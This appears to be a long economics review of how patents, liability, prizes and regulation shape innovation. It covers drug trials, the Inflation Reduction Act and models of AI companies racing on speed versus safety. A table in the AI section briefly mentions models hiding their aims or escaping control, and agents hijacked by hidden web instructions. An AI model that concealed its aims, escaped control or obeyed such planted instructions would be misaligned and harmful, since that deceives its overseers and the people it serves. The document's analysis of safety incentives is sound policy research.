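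How courts judge care can also discourage new ideas. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that courts rely too much on custom, meaning the usual practice in an industry or profession. They imagine a doctor who invents a way to stabilise the heads of accident victims that injures 2 percent of patients, compared with 5 percent for the customary method. A doctor who uses the customary method can point to common practice and may win every lawsuit, while one who uses the new method has no such defence and may have to pay whenever it fails.

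Suppose each method is used on 1,000 patients and each injury leads to $500,000 in damages if the doctor loses. The new method causes 20 injuries and costs its users $10 million. The customary method causes 50 injuries but costs its users nothing, because following custom protects them from liability. If doctors had to pay for every injury regardless of custom, the new method would cost $10 million and the customary one $25 million. The problem in this example comes from the special treatment of custom. Lower damages would shrink the cost difference but would not make the safer method cheaper to use than the customary one.

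The example is extreme because it assumes that courts always excuse the old method and never the new one. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that many inventions reach the market under current law, especially those that are much better than what they replace. But they argue that courts' reliance on custom discourages innovation and changes its direction, leading inventors to make small improvements to conventional technology and avoid breakthroughs. They suggest that courts could either stop favouring custom and compare costs and benefits, or give suitable innovations the same legal status as custom. The first reform would make cases harder to predict, since custom gives courts a fairly clear standard.

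Whether safety research crowds out other innovation also depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other's costs. *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) models a company that chooses how safe and how novel to make its product. In the model, higher liability always leads to more safety. Novelty also increases if safety work doesn't affect its cost, because a safer product sells better and the company earns more from each improvement, but novelty falls if safety work makes it much more expensive.

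Customers can still gain when novelty falls a little, because they get a safer product. They lose only when safety work raises the cost of novelty so much that the lost improvements outweigh the extra safety. Lin and Zhang also find that each company does less research of both kinds as the number of competitors grows, because it sells less and so earns less from any improvement.

*Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it might cause harm. It concludes that fines alone are generally not enough and can discourage the company from investigating. The model covers products that are hard to modify once someone has identified the harm. A company that can fix what it finds has more reason to look for dangers, so liability should work better for research that removes known dangers than for research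 that discovers new ones.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Daughety and Reinganum assume that damages cannot bankrupt the company. For very large accidents this assumption fails, and liability becomes much weaker. Suppose a research project would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. Society gains 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion in expectation. The company has $20 billion in assets, and if the accident happens there is an even chance that a court will hold it liable. The project therefore saves the company:

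0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $0.1 billion

The company would spend up to $100 million on research that is worth $1 billion to society. The even chance of escaping liability cuts the incentive in half, to $500 million, and the limit on the company's assets cuts the remainder by four-fifths, to $100 million. Courts could normally make up for an even chance of liability by doubling the damages, but this company cannot pay even the original amount.

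The limit also affects which accidents the company tries to prevent. Suppose another project would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by ten percentage points. This project is also worth $1 billion to society, but it saves the company $500 million because the company can pay those damages in full. Liability makes the second project five times as attractive to the company as the first, although the two do equal good.

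Research that makes a catastrophe less severe may have no value to the company. If research cut the harm from an accident from $100 billion to $40 billion, society would be $60 billion better off, but the company would still lose its $20 billion in assets. Liability therefore gives a judgment-proof company only a weak incentive to make such accidents less likely, and none to make them less severe unless it can bring the harm below the value of its assets.

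### What only data can settle

The models clearly predict the direction of some effects. Longer exclusivity for one line of research should make that line more attractive if rivals would otherwise copy the product while it is still useful. Starting the patent term at the first sale should favour slow projects over fast ones. Liability should increase the demand for safer designs when a company can pay the damages and can't rely on later fixes, but it could raise or lower the number of new products.

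Theory is much less useful for predicting how much an incentive will change research. A patent extension might be worth millions to a company without changing its research, if the company would have done the work anyway or if no promising project was available. Acemoglu and colleagues noted that nobody had carefully estimated how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy, though their main results depend on it. The effect of liability on novelty similarly depends on how much safety work raises the cost of other improvements, which is likely to differ between industries.

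The choice of data also matters, because a drop in product launches after a wave of lawsuits could mean that companies stopped inventing or that they kept inventing but held products back. Parchomovsky and Stein predict that some inventors will develop and even patent new products but never sell them, because the risk of liability starts with the sale. Comparing patents with product launches can help distinguish these explanations, but showing whether the products that reached the market were safer requires injury records. Even injury records help little with accidents whose damages exceed a company's assets, because such accidents are too rare to compare before and after a change in the law.

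## Models of AI companies choosing between speed and safety

A company that slows down to make its AI systems safer may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. How it responds to a patent, a lawsuit or a prize therefore depends partly on what its rivals do. Several recent models describe this competition, but none estimates how AI companies have responded to an actual change in the law. The models are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

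### How the number of companies affects safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total stock of chips is split among five companies instead of two, the companies use more of it for speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

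When more than a certain number of companies race to build AGI, its expected value is negative even for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school that they still race because a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

The same cutoff determines what happens if every company gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but it becomes more dangerous if there are many companies and safer if there are few, because few companies put enough of the extra resources into safety. A tax credit that companies could spend on any kind of research would add to their resources, so it could make AGI either safer or more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

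To apply this result, a government would need to know whether today's industry is above or below the cutoff, which depends on how likely and how damaging a catastrophe would be. The model also treats speed and safety as competing for resources, but methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback serve both, so some research involves less of a tradeoff than other research.

### Three companies and a common rule

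*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three companies. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and serves customers with the rest.

Delay can make development safer in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research at the 5 percent level removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. But delay also means more months with systems that are already dangerous, so it helps only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra months increase it.

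If no catastrophe happens, each of the three companies keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. A catastrophe at any company leaves all three with nothing. A company that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three finish at the same time.

Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Danger here means the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a racing company, the required reduction per month is:

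*N* × *r* + *k* × (*N* − 1) × *q*

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The number *k*, 7.5 percent, measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *q* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, one-half. The result is 8.25 percent, which has three parts:

- 0.25 percent makes up for receiving the money a month later.
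- 0.5 percent arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The rest falls on its rivals.
- 7.5 percent makes up for the lower chance of winning the prize.

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, only the first part remains. No company loses ground to a rival, and the companies together take all the danger into account. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction in danger one thirty-third as large.

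| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

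The 69-month result is close to a pause, with companies doing almost no capability research for years while safety knowledge builds up. If fear of a foreign rival limited the delay to a year, the common rule would achieve much less.

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share due to removing the contest depends on whether Gan does this before or after making companies count all of the danger. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. Making companies count all of the danger first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times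 as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

The contest matters less when the risk is lower. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second, and 44 percent on average.

All these numbers describe an assumed scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the size of the prize and the 50 percent research share. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that share. The contest therefore accounts for any speed the other forces can't explain, so its large role is partly a result of how Gan set its strength. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, makes companies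 choose the 50 percent share. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe, though these don't assume a race at full speed, which should be riskier.

### Why more safety research may not slow the race

In Gan's model, a law that made each of the three companies raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. A common rule on speed, with the same safety share, would lower it to 4 percent. The safety requirement achieves less because every company still has a reason to hurry. The companies even speed up, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, because delay reduces the danger by less when they know more about safety.

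The split of 25 percent for safety and 75 percent for capability research leaves nothing for customers because the model ignores what companies earn from them along the way, so the size of the response isn't realistic. The direction of the response is more believable, and Gan finds it again when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed, but they go faster, so it falls only to 66 percent. A reduction of 21 percentage points from the larger safety share would still be a very good result for any law. The model gives reason to expect less from rewards for safety research than from slowing down, but not to dismiss them.

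A reward that gets only one company to slow down would achieve even less. If one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. By the same logic, the White House Accord would not slow this race, because it sets no limit on speed.

The effect of extra safety research also depends on where its compute comes from. In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan models a single regulated company with no rivals. The regulator takes compute from customers and gives most of it to safety research early on, when the knowledge can protect against the most later danger. In the model, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability, but customers receive 11.5 percent less service during the period than they otherwise would have.

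Gan calculates that customers would lose less if the compute came from capability research, provided that capability research used more than about 64 percent of the total. Gan suggests that Anthropic may exceed this threshold, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. However, that 73 percent includes more than capability research.

Sharing all capability findings would slow the race as much as the common rule does. If every company published each finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all the others. Each would then weigh the whole danger against its own gain from finishing earlier. This works only if publication is complete and immediate, because even a short delay gives the publisher a head start and private research restarts the race. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. Companies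 that protect their methods mainly through secrecy are far from meeting these conditions.

### How exclusivity changes the prize

Gan's model suggests that exclusive rights to new AI capabilities would speed up the race by making it more valuable to be first. Tripling the prize for being first, with everything else unchanged, raises capability research to its upper limit of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. Cutting the prize to a third lowers capability research to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent.

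Whether a reward for safety research has this effect depends largely on who can collect it. Suppose every company that does specified safety research receives a reward worth as much as its existing business, wherever it finishes in the race. The prize for winning then falls from half of the industry's total value to a third. Each company has more to lose in a catastrophe and relatively less to gain from winning, so the reduction in danger needed to justify a month's delay falls from 8.25 to 5.75 percent. If only the winner could collect a reward of this size, the required reduction would instead rise to 9.3 percent.

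Exclusivity modelled on the paediatric extension for drugs would fall between these cases. Its value depends on the sales of the product it protects, so the leading company would gain most. It would leave the incentive to race unchanged if it raised the value of every company's business and of the prize by the same percentage, but it would add to the prize if only the leader had a product worth protecting.

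These calculations cover only the effect on speed. A reward that went mostly to the leader could still lower the risk if it paid for enough safety research. An equal reward makes companies more cautious only if a catastrophe would take it away, so cash that a company has already paid out to shareholders does not have this effect.

### Liability for a catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two countries, such as the United States and China, that each decide when to deploy AGI. The payoffs are:

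Deploying first: (1 − *S*) × *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

Letting the other deploy first: *S* × *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

*V* is the value of AGI that works as intended, *p* is the chance that it does, and *S* is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. *D* is the loss each country suffers if the AGI fails, and *I* is the cost of the investment. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

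Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion, has an 80 percent chance of working as intended, and costs $100 billion. A failure costs each country $10 trillion, and the first to deploy takes all the value. Deploying first has an expected payoff of minus $1.3 trillion, compared with minus $2 trillion for letting the other country go first. Each country therefore races despite expecting a loss. In this example, that happens when AGI is worth between $125 billion and about $2.6 trillion, a range called the "suicide region." Raising the cost of failure to $100 trillion makes both outcomes worse without changing the choice, which is why Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would serve as a useful warning.

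Liability can change the choice because only the country that deploys first would pay it. In the example, liability of $3.5 trillion makes deploying first no better than waiting. Closing the whole region requires liability of $10 trillion, equal to the entire loss. Tan gives a lower threshold, which falls to zero when the winner takes everything, but solving the equations it comes from gives the full loss instead.

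No court could usefully impose $10 trillion in liability. Anthropic's $131 billion in remaining funds is about 1 percent of that, and no courts might remain after the worst catastrophes. Tan suggests that developers could post collateral in advance, which would avoid the problem of collecting afterwards, but nobody has $10 trillion to post. The players in this model are governments, which are also hard to sue. Liability could still deter accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, which the richest companies could pay.

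Sharing the gains is an alternative. If the second country received half the value of AGI, neither country would have a reason to hurry. In the example, a share of about 49 percent would be enough to eliminate the region, but a quarter would not. A law that made the winner license its technology at a modest royalty would help spread the gains, while exclusive rights would concentrate them.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that holding back does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the rival deploys anyway and is just as likely to fail. But in Gan's model, each company's speed adds to the danger, so a company gains something by being cautious. In Tan's model, a country has even more reason to hurry if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In Tan's example, a five-percentage-point advantage in the chance of success adds $500 billion to the gain from going first.

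### Suppliers and their business customers

Most AI accidents are much smaller than this, and many happen when a business builds a product on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much safety training to give its AI model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add safety training of their own before competing for customers. The paper's economic model covers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk.

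Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But the supplier may invest too little. Suppose extra training would save ten agencies $1 million each, and the supplier can negotiate fees worth half the savings. If the training costs $7 million, the supplier won't do it, because it would earn only $5 million of the $10 million saved.

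Making the supplier liable for accidents has two opposing effects on safety training. It encourages training because each accident prevented saves the supplier more money. But some accidents will happen however much training the model gets, and liability for those makes the whole business less profitable. The agencies then sell less and use the model less, so each improvement in safety is worth less.

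In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest is proportional to the avoidable cost of accidents multiplied by a margin. The margin is the most any customer would pay minus the unavoidable costs. If the margin is 50 cents and avoidable accidents cost 2 cents per sale, the product is 50 × 2 = 100. If liability adds 1 cent of avoidable cost and 5 cents of unavoidable cost, the product becomes 45 × 3 = 135, and investment rises. If it adds 1 cent of avoidable cost and 20 cents of unavoidable cost, the product becomes 30 × 3 = 90, and investment falls. Supplier liability should therefore work best when it covers harm that safety training can prevent.

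Both effects come from new liability. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees to match, and nobody's investment or profit changes.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a law's effect can depend greatly on which company it targets. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each company $1 million. Adding one unit costs a company $0.5 million, and adding *x* units costs *x*² times as much. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has two.

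Suppose a law requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.8 units of safety. The developer can add none and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone, which raises the developer's profit from $1.5 million to $1.8 million. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business, but the final product is less safe than it was without the law. If the law instead required 1.5 units from the developer and 3 in the final product, safety would rise and each company would earn almost $1.9 million, because each could now count on the other's extra work.

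Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it neglects safety. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the developer has invested, and a less safe AI model earns a lower fee. Whether holding only business customers liable would backfire may therefore depend on whether their contracts make developers pay for unsafe models.

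### Which safety research customers pay for

In the models of catastrophe, companies have strong reasons to neglect safety, while in the model of everyday accidents they have reasons to invest in it. Trout makes a similar distinction. AI systems sometimes present made-up claims as fact, which discourages banks and other cautious customers from using them. A company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so competition already encourages research on it. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such advantage, because customers may never notice the difference.

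Alignment and security research both fall on either side of this line:

| Safety research | Who mainly bears the harm if it fails | Reason for a company to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: training models to follow instructions and not make things up | Customers | Strong, because it improves the product |
| Security: protecting customers' data and stopping hidden instructions on web pages from hijacking AI agents | Customers | Strong, because business customers demand it |
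| Security: protecting model weights from theft | The company, then the public | Moderate, because the company wants to keep its secrets |
| Security: preventing the use of models to make weapons | The public | Weak, apart from liability and reputation |
| Alignment: testing whether a far more capable model would hide its aims or escape control | The public | Weak, because the benefit is rare and uncertain |

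Theft of model weights can harm both the developer and the public. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and the public $10 billion in cybercrime. The developer has good reason to spend on security, but only as much as its own $1 billion loss would justify.

Trout cites a survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues as evidence that companies neglect rare disasters in particular. About as many respondents wanted safety research to get more priority when the question also mentioned biased AI decisions as an example, but fewer chose "much more". This is weak evidence, since the answers could reflect respondents' views on bias research. The reported cases of rushed testing for dangerous abilities are more direct evidence, though they concern only a few launches.

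Trout also argues that the race distorts safety decisions at least as much as companies' inability to pay damages does. A young company that loses money every year may worry more about falling behind and losing its investors than about a lawsuit over an accident that will probably never happen. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident.

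Trout proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer. Such an insurer would not care which of its customers won the race, so it could fund safety research that none of them would pay for alone. But it would have to tell which research makes a disaster less likely, with no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout's employer could gain from such a law, though the argument doesn't rely on this.

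## How patent length and patent laws changed what firms developed

Drug development is a good area to test how the length of exclusivity affects research, because public registries list clinical trials. Economists can count the treatments companies tried to develop, including those that failed, and compare them with the treatments patients needed.

### Missing cancer drugs

Budish and colleagues asked whether companies neglect prevention and early treatment because the trials take so long. In the roughly five years before 2015, US regulators approved eight lung cancer drugs, all for the most advanced form of the disease. They had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer. One of the eight, Genentech's Avastin, extended the lives of people with advanced lung cancer from 10.3 months to 12.3 months.

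Such neglect is normally hard to measure, because research that nobody started leaves no record. It is easier to measure in cancer, because doctors classify patients by organ and by how far the disease has spread, so a researcher can list every group of patients a company might have tried to treat, including the neglected ones. Survival time also predicts how long a trial will take, because regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug extends life, and this takes longer to collect when patients live longer.

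Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. One, paid for by a private company, tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread to other organs. It followed them for a median of about 13 months and took 3 years. The other, paid for by the US National Cancer Institute, tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It followed patients for a median of 9 years and took 18 years.

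Budish and colleagues matched the institute's registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, such as people with localised colon cancer. The number of trials falls steeply as survival improves:

| Patients or purpose | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Poor, but not recorded | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
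| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

Across the 201 groups, each ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival is associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lose to the disease, does not weaken the relationship.

### What blood cancers reveal

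This pattern could also arise because dying patients want new drugs more urgently, or because early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, blood cancers for which regulators accept changes in blood cell counts and related measures as evidence that a drug works. These measures, called surrogate endpoints because they stand in for survival, let companies finish trials quickly even if the patients will live for many years.

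In blood cancers, trials become more common as survival improves. If weak demand or difficult science explained why trials become rarer in other cancers, they should become rarer in blood cancers too. Blood cancers also have about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate.

Among patients who die quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers have similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers had more trials overall because they are easier to study, they should have more in these groups too. This makes it much more likely that trial length explains the difference. From the same comparison, Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research on it by 7 to 23 percent.

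Some preference for short trials is reasonable, since patients also lose from delay. To find out whether companies prefer them too strongly, Budish and colleagues compared private funders with public ones. A ten-point increase in survival goes with about 8.6 percent fewer public trials and 13 percent fewer private ones. The private decline is about half as large again as the public one. (Budish and colleagues put the difference at 35 percent, but they divide it by the private decline rather than the public one.)

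The contrast is even sharper among the longest trials. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder, all were public except six company trials, whose recorded lengths of over 60 years are probably typing errors. Prevention drugs fit the same pattern. US regulators had approved six of them, four based on surrogate endpoints and two based on mainly public trials. Tamoxifen, for example, was already a cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could prevent breast cancer in women at high risk.

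The registry names no funder for about half of the trials, and *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, a critique in Applied Clinical Trials, points out that it is not a random sample of cancer trials. This makes the overall balance of public and private trials unreliable. But these gaps would explain the difference in how public and private funders respond to survival only if the registry missed private trials more often for patients who live longer. A more serious problem is that public funders may deliberately support what companies neglect. In that case, companies still avoid slow projects too much, but comparing them with public funders no longer measures by how much.

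### The cost in lives, and the part patents play

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers. For other cancers the gains went mostly to patients with the deadliest diagnoses, as the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains. Budish and colleagues asked what would have happened if the other cancers had followed the pattern of blood cancers:

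1. Five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average.
2. In their data, going from no chance of surviving five years to certainty adds 8.1 years of life, so 13.2 points add about 1.07 years per patient.
3. Across all the Americans diagnosed with these cancers in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years of life.
4. At $100,000 a year, those years are worth $89 billion.

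The estimate is statistically very uncertain, with a range of $7 billion to $172 billion. It also includes everything patients would gain from faster trials, even the gains they would see if companies weighed delay exactly as society does. It therefore does not measure the harm from companies' excessive preference for short projects, let alone the harm from patents.

Even the absence of private trials longer than 20 years could be due to short-termism. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a dollar of profit 20 years away is worth about 6 cents, so an impatient company would avoid such a trial even if its patent never expired. In the slides for *What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019), Williams, who co-wrote the study, wrote, "Estimates cannot speak directly to patents".

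Surrogate endpoints and research subsidies should help whatever the cause, unlike a patent term that starts at the first sale. US law already makes some allowance for slow development. Since 1984, it has given some drugs an extra half year of patent life for each year spent in trials, up to five extra years, as long as the patent life left after approval does not exceed 14 years. Since 2010, biologics, which are large-molecule drugs usually made in living cells, have also had 12 years of exclusivity from approval.

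Companies have little reason to do the research needed to find a valid surrogate endpoint, since their rivals can use the result too. The best-known success came from the Framingham Heart Study, a decades-long, federally funded project that identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Companies could then test heart drugs by measuring blood pressure or cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks.

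### A law that shortened the profitable years of pills

A cleaner test of patents would change how long a company can charge high prices without changing how long development takes. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 came close to this. It lets Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. Small-molecule drugs are exempt from negotiated prices for nine years after approval, and biologics for thirteen (Vogel, Feldman and colleagues, 2025, *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare*). Small-molecule drugs are mostly pills, so critics call the difference the "pill penalty". Medicare selects drugs two years before the new prices apply, so some studies give the periods as seven and eleven years.

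The law reduces what patents are worth in later years without changing the patents themselves. This could matter most for research on new uses of a drug already on sale, because part of the protected period has passed by the time that research starts. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million trial of an existing drug for a second disease. The trial has a 40 percent chance of success and would finish eight years after the drug's first approval. Success would bring in $60 million a year for six years, until copies arrive. Without negotiation, the expected revenue is 0.4 × $360 million, or $144 million, so the company runs the trial.

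If negotiation halves revenue from the tenth year after approval, a successful drug earns only $210 million. Expected revenue falls to $84 million, so the company drops the trial. If the drug is a biologic, its revenue halves only in the final year. Expected revenue is $132 million, so the company still runs the trial.

*Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025) looked for this difference in 4,367 company-funded cancer trials that started between July 2014 and August 2024. After the law passed, the monthly number of trials fell by 45 percent for small-molecule drugs and 33 percent for biologics. A difference-in-differences comparison put the extra loss for small molecules at 4.5 trials a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 7.1. All three researchers work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a policy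 research group that drug companies fund.

NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) extended the data to June 2025. The extra loss for small molecules shrank to 3.4 trials a month. The totals also allow a rough calculation of the monthly averages for cancer:

| Trials of approved drugs | Per month before the law | Per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded, all diseases | 144.2 | 91.5 | −36.6% |
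| Government-funded, all diseases | 18.7 | 13.4 | −28.3% |
| Company-funded, small-molecule cancer drugs | about 24 | about 14 | −40.7% |
| Company-funded, biologic cancer drugs | about 17 | about 11 | −36.3% |

Much of the extra loss for small molecules is because they started with more trials. If small-molecule trials had fallen by the same percentage as biologic trials, there would have been about 15 a month, one more than the actual number. The effect of the four-year difference is therefore between one and three trials a month, depending on whether the two kinds of drug would otherwise have changed by the same percentage or by the same number. Firms may also have moved some of those trials to biologics, in which case the comparison counts each of them twice.

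The broader claim that the law reduced company trials in general is weaker. Government-funded trials, which the law should not have affected, also fell by more than a quarter. NPC attributes part of that decline to an earlier downward trend and finds no significant break when the law passed. But with fewer than 20 government trials a month, a real break would be hard to detect.

NPC's sample would also show a decline without any change in the law, because it includes only drugs approved by March 2026. A trial that started in 2016 on an unapproved drug counts if approval came at any time in the next ten years, while one that started in June 2025 counts only if approval came within nine months. This bias should affect pills and biologics similarly, so it distorts the comparison between them less.

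So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and colleagues counted company-sponsored trials more broadly, from 2015 to 2024. Kang said on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* that the total had returned to about its pre-pandemic level. Companies with drugs in the negotiations started fewer trials, but other companies made up the difference. NPC objects that counting all trials includes many that the law would hardly affect. That is a fair point about the stable total, but it doesn't explain why other companies started more trials. Medicare also picks older drugs with very high sales, so the companies that own them differ from the rest and may have been changing their research plans anyway.

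### Investment after the law

Studies of investment disagree even more. Schulthess, O'Loughlin and colleagues (2025), in *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*, argue that the law has done serious damage. Their main result, according to the Business Wire press release *New Research Reveals the Devastating Impact of the Inflation Reduction Act* (2025), is a 68 percent fall in small-molecule investment by companies valued at less than $2 billion. BioCentury's *IRA diverting early-stage investment from Medicare, small molecules* (2025) describes the analysis as industry-funded. By contrast, *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) found that research spending and biotechnology investment were both higher in the six quarters after the law passed than in the six quarters before.

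The different starting dates may explain some of the disagreement. The 68 percent figure is measured from the bill's introduction in September 2021, when interest rates were close to zero and the pandemic boom in biotechnology investment had not fully faded. By August 2022, when the bill became law, rates had risen and much of the boom was over. A study that starts in 2021 therefore counts the end of the boom as part of the law's effect, while one that compares the quarters before and after August 2022 may miss cuts that investors made earlier because they expected the law.

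Kesselheim (2025), in *Biosimilars, the IRA, and Drug Innovation*, told Congress that fears that price negotiation will harm innovation lack merit. The first small-molecule drugs up for negotiation had each earned between $14 billion and $57 billion worldwide in their first nine years. No company would abandon a drug that promising over a price cut in year ten. But companies do not know in advance which drugs will sell this well, and the argument has little bearing on trials of second uses, which start late and earn less. The Congressional Budget Office expected a small overall effect. Schulthess and colleagues quote its forecast of about two fewer new drugs over 2023–2032, five fewer in the next decade and eight fewer in the decade after that.

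Congress has apparently not changed the most relevant part of the law, the four-year difference between pills and biologics, although in July 2025 it widened an exemption for drugs that treat rare diseases. A separate bill, the EPIC Act, would give pills the same exempt period as biologics, and President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that supports fixing the pill penalty, according to the Global Coalition on Aging (2025), which favours the bill. NPC still described the four-year difference as current law in June 2026. That November, LaPointe (2026) reported in *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress* that drug-price reform had stalled. The negotiations have continued, and Gardner (2026) reports on the latest round in *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*.

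### Inventing without patents

The drug studies compare longer with shorter protection, while Moser (2005), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, compared countries that had patents with countries that had none. Countries without patents have no patent records to count, so Moser used the catalogues of two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, where inventors exhibited nearly 15,000 inventions whether or not they held patents.

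Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of invention, but strong evidence that they affected its direction. In 1851, scientific instruments made up about a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patent laws, such as Switzerland, and about a seventh of those from other countries. Inventors in countries without patents also concentrated on food processing. In both fields, rivals could not easily work out how a product was made by examining it, so secrecy protected inventors fairly well. Inventors in countries with patents worked across more industries, including machinery, which rivals could buy, take apart and copy.

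Switzerland might have specialised in instruments anyway, given its long tradition of watchmaking. The Netherlands provides a better test because it abolished patents in 1869, largely for political reasons. Food processing rose from 11 percent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 37 percent in 1876. These figures compare only two fairs, 25 years apart, and exhibits may not reflect what people invented. But the rise fits the pattern across countries and suggests that introducing patents mainly encourages work that inventors could not keep secret.

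### Patents without paying customers

Strong patents also do little to encourage research if buyers have no money. TRIPS, a 1995 trade agreement, required members of the World Trade Organization to meet minimum standards of patent protection, including for drugs. Supporters hoped this would encourage companies to work on diseases of poor countries. *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (Kyle and McGahan, 2012) compared research on different diseases as countries adopted the new rules. Drug patent protection in rich countries was associated with more research on the diseases common there, but patents in developing countries did not lead to more research on the diseases that mainly affect the poor.

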